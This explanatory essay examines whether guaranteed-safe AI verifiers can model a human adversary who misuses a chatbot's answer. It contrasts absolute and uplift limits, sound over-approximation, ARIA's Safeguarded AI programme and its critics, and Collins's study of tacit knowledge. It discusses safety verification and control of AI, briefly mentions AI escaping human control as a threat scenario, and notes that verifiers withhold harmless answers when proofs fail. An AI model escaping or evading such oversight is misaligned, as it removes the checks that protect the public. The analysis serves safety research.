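# Modeling human adversaries inside guaranteed-safe AI world models

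## What is guaranteed-safe AI, and why would it need a model of its user?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems that carry a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a mathematical proof or a proven limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) grouped several older research programmes under this name in their position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that ordinary testing can find failures but can't show that none are left. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. In a guaranteed-safe system, a piece of software called a verifier checks the AI's outputs and lets one through only if it can show that the output is acceptable.

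A user of such a chatbot might write that a routine laboratory procedure keeps failing at the same stage, describe what they have tried, and ask what to change. The user could be a biology student with a deadline the following week, or someone who wants to cause mass harm and whose project has stalled at that stage. Their messages can match word for word. The verifier must either release the good answer the chatbot has prepared or withhold it.

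### One answer, three components

The verifier uses two other components. The world model describes mathematically what may happen in the world as a result of the AI's output. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier must prove that the specification holds in the world model, or bound the probability that it fails.

Before the chatbot sends an answer, the world model takes the draft as input and returns its possible consequences. The student might finish the coursework, or misread the advice and waste a week. The attacker might get past the obstacle, and might then fail at the next one. The specification might require that nobody in a stated adversary class (a set of people defined by their skill, resources, time and number of attempts) has more than a 5 percent chance of ending up with a dangerous capability. A real limit would be far lower,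 but 5 percent keeps the arithmetic easy. The verifier then searches for a proof that the answer respects the limit. If it finds one, the chatbot sends the answer, and an outsider can check the proof. If it finds none, the chatbot withholds the answer, even if the answer is harmless and the proof was just too hard to find.

Dalrymple and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the AI, so long as the verifier and the world model together establish that the output meets the specification. This is a large part of the appeal, but it also means that people have to trust the world model instead of the AI.

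Their Definition 3.1 sets three conditions on the guarantee. The specification encodes how much risk society will accept, which people should ideally decide by deliberating together. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee, which can be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, or an assurance that its estimate converges on the right value. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, if feasible, over-approximate them conservatively. This last condition is the demanding one for misuse, because if the specification forbids helping someone get a weapon, whatever that person does next is a relevant future effect that the model has to include.

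An appendix to the paper gives the formal definition. A policy is the AI's rule for choosing actions. The world model is a function that takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system meets the definition if the result lies in a permissible range.

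A guarantee of this kind is relative to its world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the model weaken it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a specification that provably holds in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of 1 percent per step, this bound is about 90 percent over ten steps and 37 percent over a hundred.

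The proving half of the scheme is getting easier. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on it since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that the agency had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated team to develop AI for the job because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, redirects the money to tools for writing and checking formal models, with cybersecurity as the first application. She also thinks timely international agreement on running powerful AI through such gatekeepers has become less likely. Her list of possible applications includes cryptographic libraries and medical devices but no general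 chatbot.

World models have not benefited from a comparable advance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal but warns that they "remain challenging to construct".

### Rules about outputs and rules about outcomes

A verifier does not need a world model if the rule concerns only outputs. For example, checking the rule "The answer must not contain any entry on this list" requires only the answer and the list.

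Moon and Varshney (2026) give a much stronger example in *Containment Verification*. They verified PocketFlow, a small piece of software through which an AI agent takes actions such as writing files or sending data. Their proof allows the AI to attempt any action and shows that the software enforces its policy on every one. The proof therefore needs no assumptions about the AI's training, skill or intentions, though it does assume that every outside effect passes through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the guarantee covers actions such as unauthorised data transfers, but not the content of what the AI writes, such as whether a statement is true.

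A rule against helping attackers concerns what happens after the system gives its answer. The same text leads to different results for the student and the attacker, so the verifier cannot determine the result from the text alone. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar requirement, that a chatbot never give harmful advice. They write that formalising it properly would require a very detailed world model, because the harm may depend on diverse facts about the world in complicated ways.

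A developer who falls back on the list of forbidden content as a proxy for harm still relies on a world model, because whoever wrote the list decided what belonged on it by imagining what readers could do with each item. That model exists only in the writer's head, so no verifier can check it.

This person had to imagine what another person would do with the answer. For the answer to cause harm, its reader has to understand it, decide to act on it, get materials and a place to work, carry out the steps by hand, notice when something has gone wrong, and persist through failures. The outcome also depends on how skilled and patient the reader is, and on whether they have a friend in the trade. A world model that leaves out the reader therefore can't represent how an answer leads to harm.

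### How a power grid differs

Energy grids are on Ammann's list of applications, and the method fits them well. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) presents a filter that adjusts a grid controller's commands whenever safety is at risk, and a way to verify the result. The specification sets numerical limits: frequency must stay within 0.5 hertz of its nominal value, and voltage between 95 and 105 percent of its nominal value. The world model consists of equations for the generators, their control equipment and the balance of power across the network. It treats demand and renewable generation as disturbances that may vary in any way within fixed bounds on their size and speed of change. The verification method computes a set containing every state the grid could reach under any such disturbance. If that set contains no unsafe states, the modeled grid is safe.

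This model represents the people who switch on kettles only as a load with a maximum level and a maximum rate of change. One household's decision barely changes that load, whereas in the laboratory case one person's decision can determine the outcome.

Even when a model can rely on physics, the bounds matter a great deal. In their verification runs, Albustami and colleagues raised every load by 2 percent in less than a second, which is a mild disturbance. In a simulation where the loads rose by 20 percent, the filter kept a large test network from collapsing but could not keep every voltage inside the band.

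Size alone need not prevent safety certification. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. They used monotonicity, the property that raising a state or an input never lowers the system's response, which lets a verifier check a limited number of boundary cases instead of searching the whole space. Engineers can often infer monotonicity from physical laws or a network's layout, but they have no such laws for a novice's progress at the laboratory bench.

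### Sound, precise and worst-case

The enclosure in the grid proof can be too large without spoiling the proof, because it is a sound over-approximation. Such a model allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more, so anything proved safe in the model is safe in reality. Precision, a separate virtue, means allowing little beyond what can really happen.

An example with invented figures shows how the two can differ. Suppose our attacker works alone and has a 3 percent chance of success with the chatbot's answer, though nobody knows this.

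| The model puts the chance at | Sound? | Can it prove the 5 percent limit? |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 1 percent | no | yes, but the proof is worthless |
| between 0 and 4 percent | yes | yes |
| between 0 and 100 percent | yes | no |

The first model is as precise as possible, but it excludes the truth. A verifier that relied on it would also "prove" a limit of 2 percent, which the real attacker breaks. With the middle model, the proof of the 5 percent limit is valid. That model could not prove a limit of 3.5 percent, even though that limit also holds, because a sound verifier rejects some safe answers in order never to pass an unsafe one. Albustami and colleagues call their own certificate "sound and one-sided" for the same reason. The last model is correct but useless, because its bound is vacuous, meaning true but too loose to rule anything out.

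The example so far assumes that the attacker works alone. Now suppose that this is uncertain too. After receiving the answer, the attacker might abandon the project, with no chance of success, continue alone, with a 3 percent chance, or take the answer to a skilled friend, with an 8 percent chance. A probabilistic model assigns probabilities to these options. If they are 70, 20 and 10 percent, the overall chance of success is 1.4 percent, well below the limit, so the verifier releases the answer.

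The alternative is nondeterminism, a term from computer science that does not refer to randomness. A nondeterministic model gives the set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the proof has to hold for each one. The friend, at 8 percent, exceeds the limit, so the answer is withheld however unlikely the friend is. Alavi and colleagues apply the same idea to a physical system when they define robust safety as safety under every admissible sequence of disturbances.

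One model can combine the two treatments, which is why the world model in the formal definition returns a set of distributions. Each distribution can represent one course of action the attacker might choose, and its probabilities can represent the randomness that remains after that choice.

The two treatments reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty comes with a probability, which new evidence can revise. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, has no assigned probability, either because the evidence is too thin or because there is no stable frequency to estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both, and they propose nondeterminism as one way to deal with human behaviour. The 1.4 percent figure is only as good as the weights used to calculate it. Using the 8 percent figure avoids the need for weights, but the least likely course then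 determines the result for everyone, including the student.

### The person in the model

In the laboratory case, a specification could limit uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of success with the AI compared with the same person without it, instead of the total chance of harm. Ammann mentions specifications of roughly this form, which cap the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would be if the AI did nothing.

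Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice or from other people and that written instructions do not fully convey. If the stalled procedure depends on it, the chatbot's answer can be correct and still leave the reader stuck.

Both ideas make the model harder to build because they depend on facts about the reader that the message does not reveal, namely what this person could already do and what hands-on skills they already have. The verifier still needs some description of the reader. This could be a model that predicts what people with a given background can learn and do, accurately enough to support a proof. Or it could be only an upper bound on what anyone in the adversary class could achieve, with no account of how they would achieve it. A bound is easier to defend, but if it is too loose, the student never gets an answer. It is unclear whether anyone can model a person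 well enough for a proof, or can only bound what that person could do.

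## What do supporters and critics say about modeling people?

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI disagree about how well anyone can model a person, and their claims have become more modest since 2023. Critics think even the more modest claims are overstated.

### "Eliminate misuse"

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the earliest and most ambitious claim in *Provably safe systems*: "Proof-carrying AGI and PCH can also eliminate misuse." AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. A proof-carrying program comes with a computer-checkable proof that it meets its specification. PCH (provably compliant hardware) runs only programs that have such a proof.

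Tegmark and Omohundro argue that someone who uses the AI over the internet can't talk it into doing what it provably cannot do. Someone who downloads the AI still needs a computer to run it, and compliant hardware would reject any version that breaks the rules. The hardware argument depends on global standards that bind every maker of sufficiently powerful chips. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that today people with bad intentions can run open models on any machines they can get.

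Even with the hardware in place, the argument only covers harms that the specification describes. Turning "Never help anyone build a weapon" into a mathematical statement requires some account of what readers do with answers. Tegmark and Omohundro assert that social systems, like physical and digital ones, "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". But the problems they describe as already well specified concern computers: logins, blockchains, privacy protocols and infrastructure controls. They list a formal treatment of governance as an open challenge. When they discuss a bioterrorist plot, they impose proof requirements on the AI, the chips and the equipment at every stage, but do not predict what the terrorists will do.

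Omohundro later wrote, in a comment on a 2025 post by Ammann, that security needs "a model of the adversary". He meant someone attacking a system. If that person can reach it only through its designed digital channels, proofs about the software are enough. Such a model covers how an attacker can reach the system but leaves out their patience and skill. In the laboratory case, the attacker asks a question, gets an answer and does the harm somewhere else, without breaking into anything.

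Tegmark and Omohundro also treat a missing proof as a warning. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This reasoning holds when the axioms fully describe the machine. If they describe a person only loosely, the violation may be possible under the description but not in reality. For example, the 5 percent limit can't be proved from a vacuous model of the attacker, even when the limit holds.

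### Interpretable or accurate

Tegmark and Omohundro both signed the 2024 position paper, which is more cautious. In it, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that many world models will have to include human behaviour, but find it "dubious" to assume that a model of it can be both interpretable and highly accurate. People are very complex, and a model that predicted them accurately would itself be an AGI. The scheme was meant to let people trust a world model they understand instead of an AI they don't, but if the world model contains an AGI, they would again have to trust an AI they don't understand.

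This is why they use nondeterminism. A set of possible behaviours can stay readable because nobody has to explain why a person would pick one over another.

Dalrymple and colleagues would also let the rigour vary within one system. Their scale of world models starts at Level 0, which has no explicit model. Level 1 is a black-box simulator learned from data, Level 3 uses causal models that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 requires a proof that the model is faithful to the laws of physics. At Level 5 the specification holds in every possible world, so the verifier needs no model. A developer might treat sensors at Level 5 and social phenomena at a lower level. That is sensible when the main risks lie in the engineering, but in the laboratory case the answer can lead to harm only through what a person does, so rigour in other parts of the model adds little.

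Many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that escapes human control by reliably carrying out complicated plans. Supporters argue that if an AI can do that, the world, despite its complexity, must be predictable enough for people to model adequately. This is a fair point about loss of control, but it doesn't apply to misuse. An answer that raises a novice's chance of success from 1 to 3 percent can be dangerous even though nobody, including the AI, can predict what that novice will do.

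Dalrymple and colleagues also consider requiring that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to extract the AI's beliefs, which is difficult with a black box. Misuse adds another problem, because whether the AI believes its advice is harmful would depend on its guess about who is asking. The AI would still contain a model of the user, and the verifier couldn't check it.

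### Why averages don't help with a lone attacker

Ammann, another signatory of the 2024 paper, narrowed the scope further in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She thinks the approach suits domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics. She writes that it is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions in ways that something like the law of large numbers can't smooth out. She also doesn't consider it promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable.

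Under the law of large numbers, the average of many independent random events settles near its expected value. Suppose each of a million households independently has a 5 percent chance of running a kettle at a given moment. The expected number of kettles is 50,000, with a standard deviation of about 220, so the total will almost never be off by more than 1,000. The grid operator doesn't need to know anything about any particular household. This estimate fails when households stop deciding separately, as at half-time in a big football match, when the total jumps.

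Group averages are of little help in predicting what a lone attacker will do. Unless many similar people have been observed attempting the same thing, there is no stable frequency for estimating the attacker's chance of success. An average over a thousand readers, most of them students, would hardly reflect the one who is skilled and malicious.

Total household load becomes steadier relative to its size as households are added, but adding attackers raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If twenty people each have an independent 3 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46 percent. One success is enough to cause the harm, so a model of misuse has to be right about exceptional people.

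Ammann would use the method to secure things like power grids, water supplies and software, so that attackers have fewer weaknesses to exploit. She wouldn't use it to vet an AI's conversations with the public, even though she intends it for AI more capable than systems that could already help rogue actors cause large-scale harm.

### "You've just moved it around a bit"

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, objects to the world model itself. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that the model only moves the problem, because supporters must then convince everyone that it matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on direct threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

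One supporter, in the discussion under Ammann's post, says the proofs confine any remaining error to the gap between the world model and the world, or between the specification and what people really want. Hatfield-Dodds could almost accept this description of the benefit. Confining error this way is real progress for a firewall, but in the laboratory case nearly all the difficulty was in those gaps to begin with.

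Some people propose building AI only as a tool that answers questions and takes no actions. Hatfield-Dodds predicts that somebody will promptly ask the tool what a robot should do next, feed the answer to the robot and repeat. A proof about the tool that leaves out its users would not cover this use.

In a blunter comment under Ammann's post, he complained that advocates restrict the method to well-understood domains and exclude natural language when discussing feasibility, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when discussing importance. He conceded that these are often different advocates. He called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible, and asked for a demonstration. A defender replied that the position paper was less than a year old and that nobody had promised significant projects for 2024.

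Another commenter, who broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds, asked Ammann: "Can you sketch out how one produces a sound overapproximation of human psychology?" The commenter was worried about AI that manipulates people, but anyone modeling an attacker faces the same question. One reader suggested that people are safe from any manipulative message shorter than some number of bits, but admitted that nobody knows the number. This proposal limits the length of the message and involves hardly any psychology. It also concerns people an AI might manipulate, whereas an attacker wants the information and will work to use it.

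### Does nondeterminism answer the question?

Formally, the set of everything a human could possibly do is a sound over-approximation of human behaviour, and for some purposes it is tight enough. Suppose a factory robot stops within a fifth of a second once anyone comes within three metres of its reach. Nobody runs faster than 13 metres per second, so nobody can cover more than 2.6 metres before the robot stops. The proof holds even if the person is drunk or trying to get hurt.

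Bounding a person's movements works because the harm depends on where the person's body is, and physics limits how fast a body moves. No such obvious limit applies to what a determined person might learn in the lab, or whom they might ask for help.

Let B be the set of behaviours in the model. The verifier has to show that

max over b in B of P(success | answer, b) ≤ 5 percent.

Adding a behaviour to B can never lower the maximum. The answer already fails with the skilled friend in B, at 8 percent. If the attacker might also hire a professional, the maximum could be 30 percent. A developer who wants to lower it has to remove behaviours from B, and each removal is a claim about people that needs evidence. The developer could define the adversary class to exclude anyone with a skilled friend or the money for a professional, but then the guarantee wouldn't cover those people, and the verifier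 can't identify them from a message.

An attacker can choose to carry on alone, but whether they succeed depends on their skill, their luck and the difficulty of the task. The 3 percent chance of succeeding alone represents all three. A nondeterministic model can replace that figure with a range, but somebody still has to justify the top of the range.

Nondeterminism resolves the objection that people are unpredictable, but it doesn't supply a bound tight enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds doubted that such a bound could be found. "Risible" is too strong as a general verdict, because the power-grid proof relies on a non-vacuous over-approximation that includes people as a load with known limits. But nobody in this exchange produced a non-vacuous over-approximation of a hostile person reading an AI's answer.

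Supporters have a fallback for when a world model is wrong. Ammann wants systems to compare what they observe with what the model predicts, and some designs switch to a simpler backup controller when the two disagree. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but notes that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The fallback suits a power grid, which has sensors throughout. But after a chatbot sends an answer, nobody is monitoring what the attacker does with it, and no backup controller can take it back.

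### What became of ARIA's programme

The largest funded programme in the field, ARIA's Safeguarded AI, has moved away from this problem. Under its original thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable gatekeepers.

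When ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand in November 2025, applications were about to close, and Dalrymple said he would more likely than not have picked nobody. The strand's £18 million went to the tools. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between critical sites, such as power and water systems. That plan also includes an attacker, but only as a source of network traffic, and a proof can cover all possible traffic.

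By May 2026 Ammann was programme director and had changed the programme's aim from consensus on gatekeepers to making society more resilient. The tools strand was fully funded, some money for applications remained, and the programme was due to finish at the end of 2027. Several of the later applications on her list, such as epidemics and transport planning, involve large numbers of people. For scientific models with uncertain causes, she suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. Checking consistency would be a poor substitute in misuse cases, because a consistent model of an attacker can still be wrong.

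The programme is also designing a modeling language that can express Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. A developer could use it to model a nondeterministic attacker, but would still have to know which behaviours to include.

Dalrymple announced his departure from ARIA in April 2026 and has since taken up a different approach to alignment, which he discusses in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He still favours the engineering plan of keeping unsafe AI in a containment vessel, "kind of like uranium", and releasing only products that come with proofs. He has in mind software and small single-purpose neural networks, which are very different from advice to a stranger about a stalled laboratory procedure.

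## What must the model of a person contain, and which way must it err?

To cover misuse, a world model has to describe a person who learns, spends money and runs out of time. Engineers usually model a changing system with a state, made up of the quantities that matter, and a rule for how that state changes. For someone with a stalled laboratory project, the state has at least six parts: knowledge, practical skill, materials (including anything already made), money, time left and attempts left.

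The rule's inputs include the chatbot's answer and the person's own choice, which might be to practise, buy better materials, try again or give up. It therefore returns one probability distribution over the next state for each choice.

An answer can help an attacker by saving time, even if it doesn't make them more skilled. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attacker has time for only one. If the answer removes a delay and leaves time for three independent attempts, the overall chance rises to 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3 percent. A model that tracked only knowledge and skill would miss this increase. The model also needs to track knowledge and skill separately, because an answer can supply facts without supplying tacit knowledge.

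The developer of a public chatbot can't directly observe any of the six. They see messages, their timing and perhaps some account details. A well-informed question suggests that the user knows the subject, though a friend or another AI may have written it. A naive question is even weaker evidence of what the user knows, because an expert can pretend to be a beginner. The attacker can also lie about their materials and failed attempts. A university that runs the chatbot in its own teaching laboratory could observe far more, such as which students are enrolled, what materials they have taken and how long they have spent at the bench.

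Without such observations, the guarantee has to cover every state in which a member of the adversary class could start. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides attackers into five classes, levels OC1 to OC5, and each of its scenarios combines one level with a type of target and a kind of attack. Knowing an attacker's level narrows the possible starting states, but people at the same level still differ, and a proof has to hold for all of them.

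### Two ways to write the limit

The 5 percent limit on the attacker's chance of success is an absolute specification:

P(success with the answer) ≤ t

Success here means that the person ends up with the dangerous capability, and t is 5 percent. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating and regulating AI risk, uses a broader absolute measure, the expected harm from an AI system's behaviour over a stated period. If only one outcome is harmful, and it always does the same amount of harm, limiting expected harm is equivalent to limiting that outcome's probability.

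An uplift specification limits a difference instead:

P(success with the answer) − P(success without it) ≤ d

Ammann's "do-nothing" comparison is similar, but it could mean either a difference or a ratio. A rise from 1 to 3 percent and a rise from one in a million to three in a million are both threefold, but the second leads to far fewer extra successes, so the difference is a better guide to harm.

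The uplift limit compares what happens when the attacker has the answer with what happens when they don't, and only one of these ever occurs. If the attacker succeeds with the answer, that alone doesn't show whether they would have succeeded without it. Verification researchers use the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement, like this one, that relates several runs of a system. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) traces the term to Clarkson and Schneider in 2008. Dalrymple and colleagues allow hyperproperties in safety specifications. Under their tentative definition, an event causes harm if the outcome is worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. By that test, the answer does no harm if the attacker would have succeeded anyway.

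Requirements that compare two runs can be hard to verify. *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2021) describes a standard method, which is to join copies of the system and check them as a single larger system. For systems that mix choice with chance, the general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. But *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is much easier when the requirement only compares the probabilities of events. Its algorithms often run in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the model.

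An example in their earlier paper, *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (2025), has almost the same form as an uplift limit. The property to check is whether the chance of reaching a target is at least 10 percentage points higher from one starting state than from another, whatever choices anyone makes along the way. For uplift, the two starting states would be the attacker with and without the answer. The calculation is therefore feasible if someone can supply a sound model of the attacker.

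### Overrating the attacker

Safety engineers often allow for uncertainty by assuming the worst, and this works when the limit is absolute. If the model overestimates the attacker's chance as 90 percent when it is 3 percent, the student loses out, but the attacker gets nothing.

The same habit can produce a false proof of an uplift limit. Suppose the limit is 1.5 percentage points:

| | Chance with the answer | Chance without it | Uplift | Within the limit? |
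|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 3 percent | 1 percent | 2 points | no |
| Model that overrates the attacker | 90 percent | 89 percent | 1 point | yes |

The verifier certifies the answer even though the real uplift exceeds the limit. The model's estimates are far too high in both cases. It gives the attacker an 89 percent chance of success without the answer, so the most uplift it can predict is 11 points. Overrating the attacker therefore makes the answer look safer than it is, although high estimates seem cautious.

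Underrating the attacker can also make the uplift look too small. A model could describe someone too unskilled to use the answer, whose chance of success is 0.2 percent with it and 0.1 percent without it. The uplift would then appear to be 0.1 percentage points. The people who gain most may well be in the middle, skilled enough to use the answer but not skilled enough to succeed without it.

A sound uplift proof needs errors in opposite directions. Let U be a number at least as high as the true chance with the answer, and L a number no higher than the true chance without it. Then

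true uplift = P(with) − P(without) ≤ U − L

and the verifier can release the answer if U − L is at most d. One pessimistic description of the attacker can't supply both numbers, because giving the attacker more skill usually raises both chances. The model has to be generous about what the person can do with the answer and stingy about what they can do without it.

The estimate of how much risk language models add depends heavily on the estimate of risk without them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which analysts first estimate the risk without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert feedback, and then work out how much the models add. If the first estimate is one point too high and the estimate with models is right, the calculated increase is one point too low.

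### The same person in both cases

Subtracting L from U is safe, but the result can be much larger than anyone's real uplift. Suppose the adversary class contains three people:

| Person | Chance without the answer | Chance with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner working alone | 0.2 percent | 1 percent | 0.8 points |
| Our attacker, working alone | 1 percent | 3 percent | 2 points |
| Attacker with a skilled friend | 2 percent | 8 percent | 6 points |

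A verifier given only the ranges has to allow for 8 percent with the answer and 0.2 percent without it, which gives a bound of 7.8 points. That bound is true, but nobody in the class gains that much, because the 8 percent belongs to the attacker with the skilled friend and the 0.2 percent to the beginner.

The tighter sound form keeps the same person on both sides:

max over every person in the class of [P(success with the answer) − P(success without it)] ≤ d

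Here the maximum is 6 points. If the model gives only a range for each person, the verifier can subtract that person's lowest unassisted chance from their highest assisted chance, then take the largest result in the class. Any unknown fact that affects both cases, such as the difficulty of the procedure, should also have the same value in both.

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) addresses the same problem in business decisions. It seeks a guarantee that a new strategy will do at least as well as the company's current one, even though the model of the business is inaccurate. The standard test compared a pessimistic estimate of the new strategy with an optimistic estimate of the current one. When the model is uncertain enough, the current strategy can fail this test against itself.

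The equivalent in the laboratory case is a blank message. It helps nobody, so the chances range from 0.2 to 2 percent both with and without it. Subtracting the lowest chance without the message from the highest chance with it gives 1.8 points, so a verifier with a limit of 1.5 points would block it. Comparing the two chances for the same person gives the correct difference of zero.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses a statistical version of the same idea, in which one probability distribution must account for the results of both the new policy and the baseline. It compares averages over a population, which isn't enough for misuse. In the table, the average uplift is about 2.9 points, below a limit of 5, but the attacker with the skilled friend gains 6.

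The tighter bound can be much harder to compute. Petrik and colleagues proved that their exact problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. It becomes tractable when the results of the current strategy are known precisely. Good knowledge of the unassisted case would help with attackers too, because the uplift limit could then take the form

P(success with the answer) ≤ P(success without it) + d

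with a known number on the right. Each person would in effect have their own absolute limit, and overrating what they could do with the answer would be safe again. But the developer would need that number for every kind of person in the class, and trials can measure it only for the kinds of people who take part.

### What if the attacker may do anything?

"The same person" has to cover more than skills and resources. Gerlach and colleagues prove that when a strategy can depend on where it starts, requiring the same strategy in both cases is no stricter than allowing two different ones. For example, an attacker could work hard if the answer arrives and otherwise do nothing. Their chance of success is then 3 percent with the answer and zero without it, so the uplift is 3 percentage points instead of 2. If the model allows everyone this strategy, the uplift limit becomes an absolute limit on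 the chance of success with the answer, and comparing the two cases serves no purpose.

The developer could instead assume that people try their hardest in both cases. That restores the comparison but ignores that the answer may keep someone going who would otherwise have given up when the procedure stalled. In that case, the answer contributed to whatever follows. To count such people without assuming that everyone is like them, the developer needs evidence about who gives up and why.

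If the model is purely nondeterministic and allows any attacker any chance of success between 0 and 100 percent, its bound is vacuous under the absolute limit. The verifier then has to withhold nearly every answer the biology student would find useful.

Under the uplift limit, a sound verifier calculates how much the answer raises each possible person's chance of success, then takes the largest difference. A nondeterministic model includes someone who is certain to fail without the answer and certain to succeed with it, so the largest difference is 100 percentage points and the verifier withholds nearly everything. If the verifier instead finds the worst case with the answer and the worst case without it before subtracting, both are 100 percent and the difference is zero, so it releases everything, including complete instructions for a weapon. If the verifier takes the maximum last, nondeterminism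 is as safe for uplift as it is for an absolute limit, but also just as restrictive.

### Which limit should a regulator want?

An absolute limit caps the chance of a disaster, which is what the public cares about. It also fits existing practice, since an established international guide for safety standards defines risk by the probability and severity of harm (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). An absolute limit requires no estimate of what would have happened without the AI, and overrating attackers can't produce a false proof.

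A fixed limit on an adversary's chance of success causes problems when the adversary class includes someone who is already dangerous. If a trained specialist has a 6 percent chance of success without any AI, no output can satisfy a 5 percent limit, not even a blank message. If specialists were excluded from the class, the limit wouldn't cover them. Raising the limit to 10 percent would allow an answer that increased a beginner's chance of success from 0.2 percent to 9 percent.

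An uplift limit avoids this by holding the AI responsible only for what it adds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues for applying this approach to models that anyone can download, because such a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that people can already get cheaply elsewhere. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that added risk is also generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context.

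But the regulator has to decide what "without the AI" means. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and found that developers were inconsistent about which they used. If the baseline includes earlier models and each new model can add up to 1.5 points, twenty models in a row can raise an attacker's chance of success from 1 percent to 31 percent without any of them breaking the limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends watching for substantial increases over standard tools such as internet searches, but warns that small increases can accumulate in this way.

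Several large developers had already allowed themselves to change the baseline. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that the safety frameworks of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to competitors' models when assessing added risk. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model without comparable ones, provided the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

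The same drift can happen within one conversation. If the verifier compares each answer with the situation just before it, an attacker can collect twenty small increases by asking twenty questions. The limit therefore has to apply to the total increase over the whole conversation, measured against having no conversation at all.

A regulator could reasonably want both kinds of limit. Each developer would prove an uplift limit for every person in the class, measured against an unassisted case fixed at a date before modern AI. The regulator would derive those uplift limits from an absolute limit, much as *CENTRY* proposes setting acceptable limits for each component of an AI system. If the best-placed attacker in the class has a 2 percent chance of success without AI and the public will accept 5 percent, all the developers together can add at most 3 percentage points. But adding up the developers'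 separate uplifts can understate the combined risk, because two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone, as Williams and colleagues warn. The assisted case should therefore include any other AI systems the attacker can use.

The choice of limit also affects which of a developer's claims a regulator should doubt. A developer who wants approval has a reason to describe attackers as incompetent under an absolute limit, but as already highly capable under an uplift limit. The developer might support the second description by arguing that everything attackers need is on the internet, and a regulator could easily mistake that description for caution.

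## Why does information not turn directly into a capability?

Sociologists have been collecting evidence since the early 1970s that being able to read instructions is not enough to carry them out, starting with studies of physicists who had no harmful intent. A developer who argues that everything attackers need is on the internet is assuming that reading is enough.

### A laser nobody could build from the papers

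In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser. It was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he interviewed had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried and the sources included internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there. Another British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but couldn't get it to work and gave up.

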